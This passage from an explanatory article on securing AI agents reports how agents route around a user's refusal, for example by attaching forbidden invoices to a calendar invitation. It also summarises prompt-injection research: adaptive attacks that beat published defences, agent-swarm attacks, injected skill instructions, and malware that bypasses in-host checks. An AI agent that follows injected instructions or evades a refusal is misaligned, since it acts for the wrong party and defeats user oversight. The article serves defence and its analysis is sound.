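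ClawGuard reduced the success rate of MCPTox attacks to 12.8% for GPT-5.4 and to zero for Claude. Some attacks through skills still succeeded because they changed the agent's judgment without needing a forbidden tool call. One skill included an instruction to give environmentally friendly websites a high score without reviewing them.

In tests without attacks, agents with ClawGuard completed 87.4% as many tasks as undefended agents when the software refused every request for approval, and 95.1% as many with up to three approvals per task. The software also refused every request in the attack tests, so the protection figures apply to the setting that produced the 87.4% result. A user who approves some requests would get the same protection only by rejecting every harmful one.

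### Attackers who adapt

Filters and model training both rely on a model to recognise or resist hostile text, so an attacker can keep rewriting the text until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get around a model's restrictions). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences:

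- Two defences changed the prompt, either by marking text according to its source or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Success rates rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%.
- Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

Many successful attack texts presented the harmful step as company policy or as something the agent had to do before finishing the user's task. A detector that blocked all such text would also block much ordinary office mail. Nasr and colleagues gave their software the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing Ruth wouldn't have. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

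Models have improved since then. By autumn 2026, attacks collected in a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, then tested whether a stronger attacker would succeed more often. Their attacker was a group of 16 agents in eight teams, and each agent could try 20 texts. The agents shared notes and could read each other's best attempts.

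The researchers tested 100 scenarios in which the attacker had to make the model call an unrelated tool with the right arguments. In one, the attacker had to get an agent that had just booked a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three models with downloadable weights, each held out in 1%.

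The result depended heavily on which model ran the attack. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. A perfect score may therefore mean only that the attacker was too weak.

Google and other vendors could reasonably reply that recording blood pressure is harmless, and that a model that does so might still refuse to send invoices to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to test whether the model follows instructions from the wrong person, and they point out that harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using up to 25 attempts in each.

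Gemini 4 Argon's eventual failure in 34% of scenarios therefore doesn't mean that one email would have a 34% chance of fooling Ruth's agent. But it is good evidence that a company shouldn't rely on the model alone, as Kurakin and colleagues also conclude.

Rules enforced by ordinary software have held up better so far. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks on Progent, which enforces such rules, and raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to only 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kurakin's swarm would be a harder test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a program that checked the model's answers for secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. However, a program can find a known password far more easily than recognise a sentence that hints at a confidential meeting.

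### What a person can usefully approve

Most of these systems ask the user when they can't decide whether to allow an action, but the user often gets too little information to decide either. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask for approval without giving any context. Claude Code shows the command by default, which helps programmers more than other users. But even a programmer can't tell what the script will do from the command `python3 setup.py`.

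That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had permission to act without asking, often because the user didn't want to answer hundreds of approval prompts. In 31, the approval prompt hadn't explained what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

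Some evidence suggests that people also check less carefully with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, and the agents' changes didn't get smaller. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, but the drop in comments is also consistent with reviewers checking less carefully out of habit.

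Evidence from code review applies only indirectly to permission prompts, because reviewing code is a different task from answering a prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, offers a hypothesis for others to test: people check less closely as prompts increase. This hypothesis is likely enough that a company should save prompts for decisions that matter.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends choosing those decisions by how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. For Ruth, that could mean:

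| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Search the "Travel" folder or compare hotels | Run without asking |
| Save a draft expense claim | Run without asking, and keep an undo button |
| Submit the claim | Ask, showing the amount and the original invoice |
| Book a room that she can't cancel | Ask, showing the hotel, dates and price |
| Send an attachment to a new address | Ask, showing the recipient and the file |
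| Add an MCP server or turn off the sandbox | Block, and leave it to an administrator |

The prompt for the claim would give Ruth a chance to notice the €1,400, which Progent's example rules would have let through.

Refusing one action may not be enough to stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another way to finish a task after the user says no. If Ruth refused to let the agent email the invoices, it might try to attach them to a calendar invitation. She needs a way to forbid a result, such as the invoices reaching anyone outside the company.

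### A hijacked library inside the host

Rules on tool calls cover only what the model asks for, but a hijacked library can act without the model, as the LiteLLM malware did. If a company ran Progent or CaMeL's interpreter in the same program as the library, the malware might be able to switch off the checks. Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change the agent's internals, but a hijacked library can. Progent can also run as a separate proxy, but the library could bypass it by opening its own network connections.

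The sandbox is the layer that can stop this, but only if it encloses the whole host and something outside the host enforces it. Codex's sandbox would not be enough because it covers only the tool that runs commands. If the operating system or a separate proxy blocked every address that wasn't on Ruth's list, the malware couldn't send anything directly to the attackers' server. If a broker outside the sandbox held the keys, the malware would also find much less to steal.

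The malware could still read Ruth's prompts and make requests through the broker while it was running. If the broker allowed mail to any address, the malware could email her invoices to the attackers. The broker itself needs to limit recipients, because the malware could ignore any limits in the host. Once the company discovered the malware, it could delete the container without having to assume that the attackers had copied every key.

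The broker then becomes the most valuable target. A LiteLLM gateway already does part of a broker's job, and when attackers hijacked LiteLLM, their code could read the model keys the gateway held. A broker should therefore be a small program with few dependencies, all pinned, and run in its own sandbox. A model gateway may need to contact only its database and a few model vendors, so allowing only those destinations could have kept the stolen keys from reaching the attackers' server.
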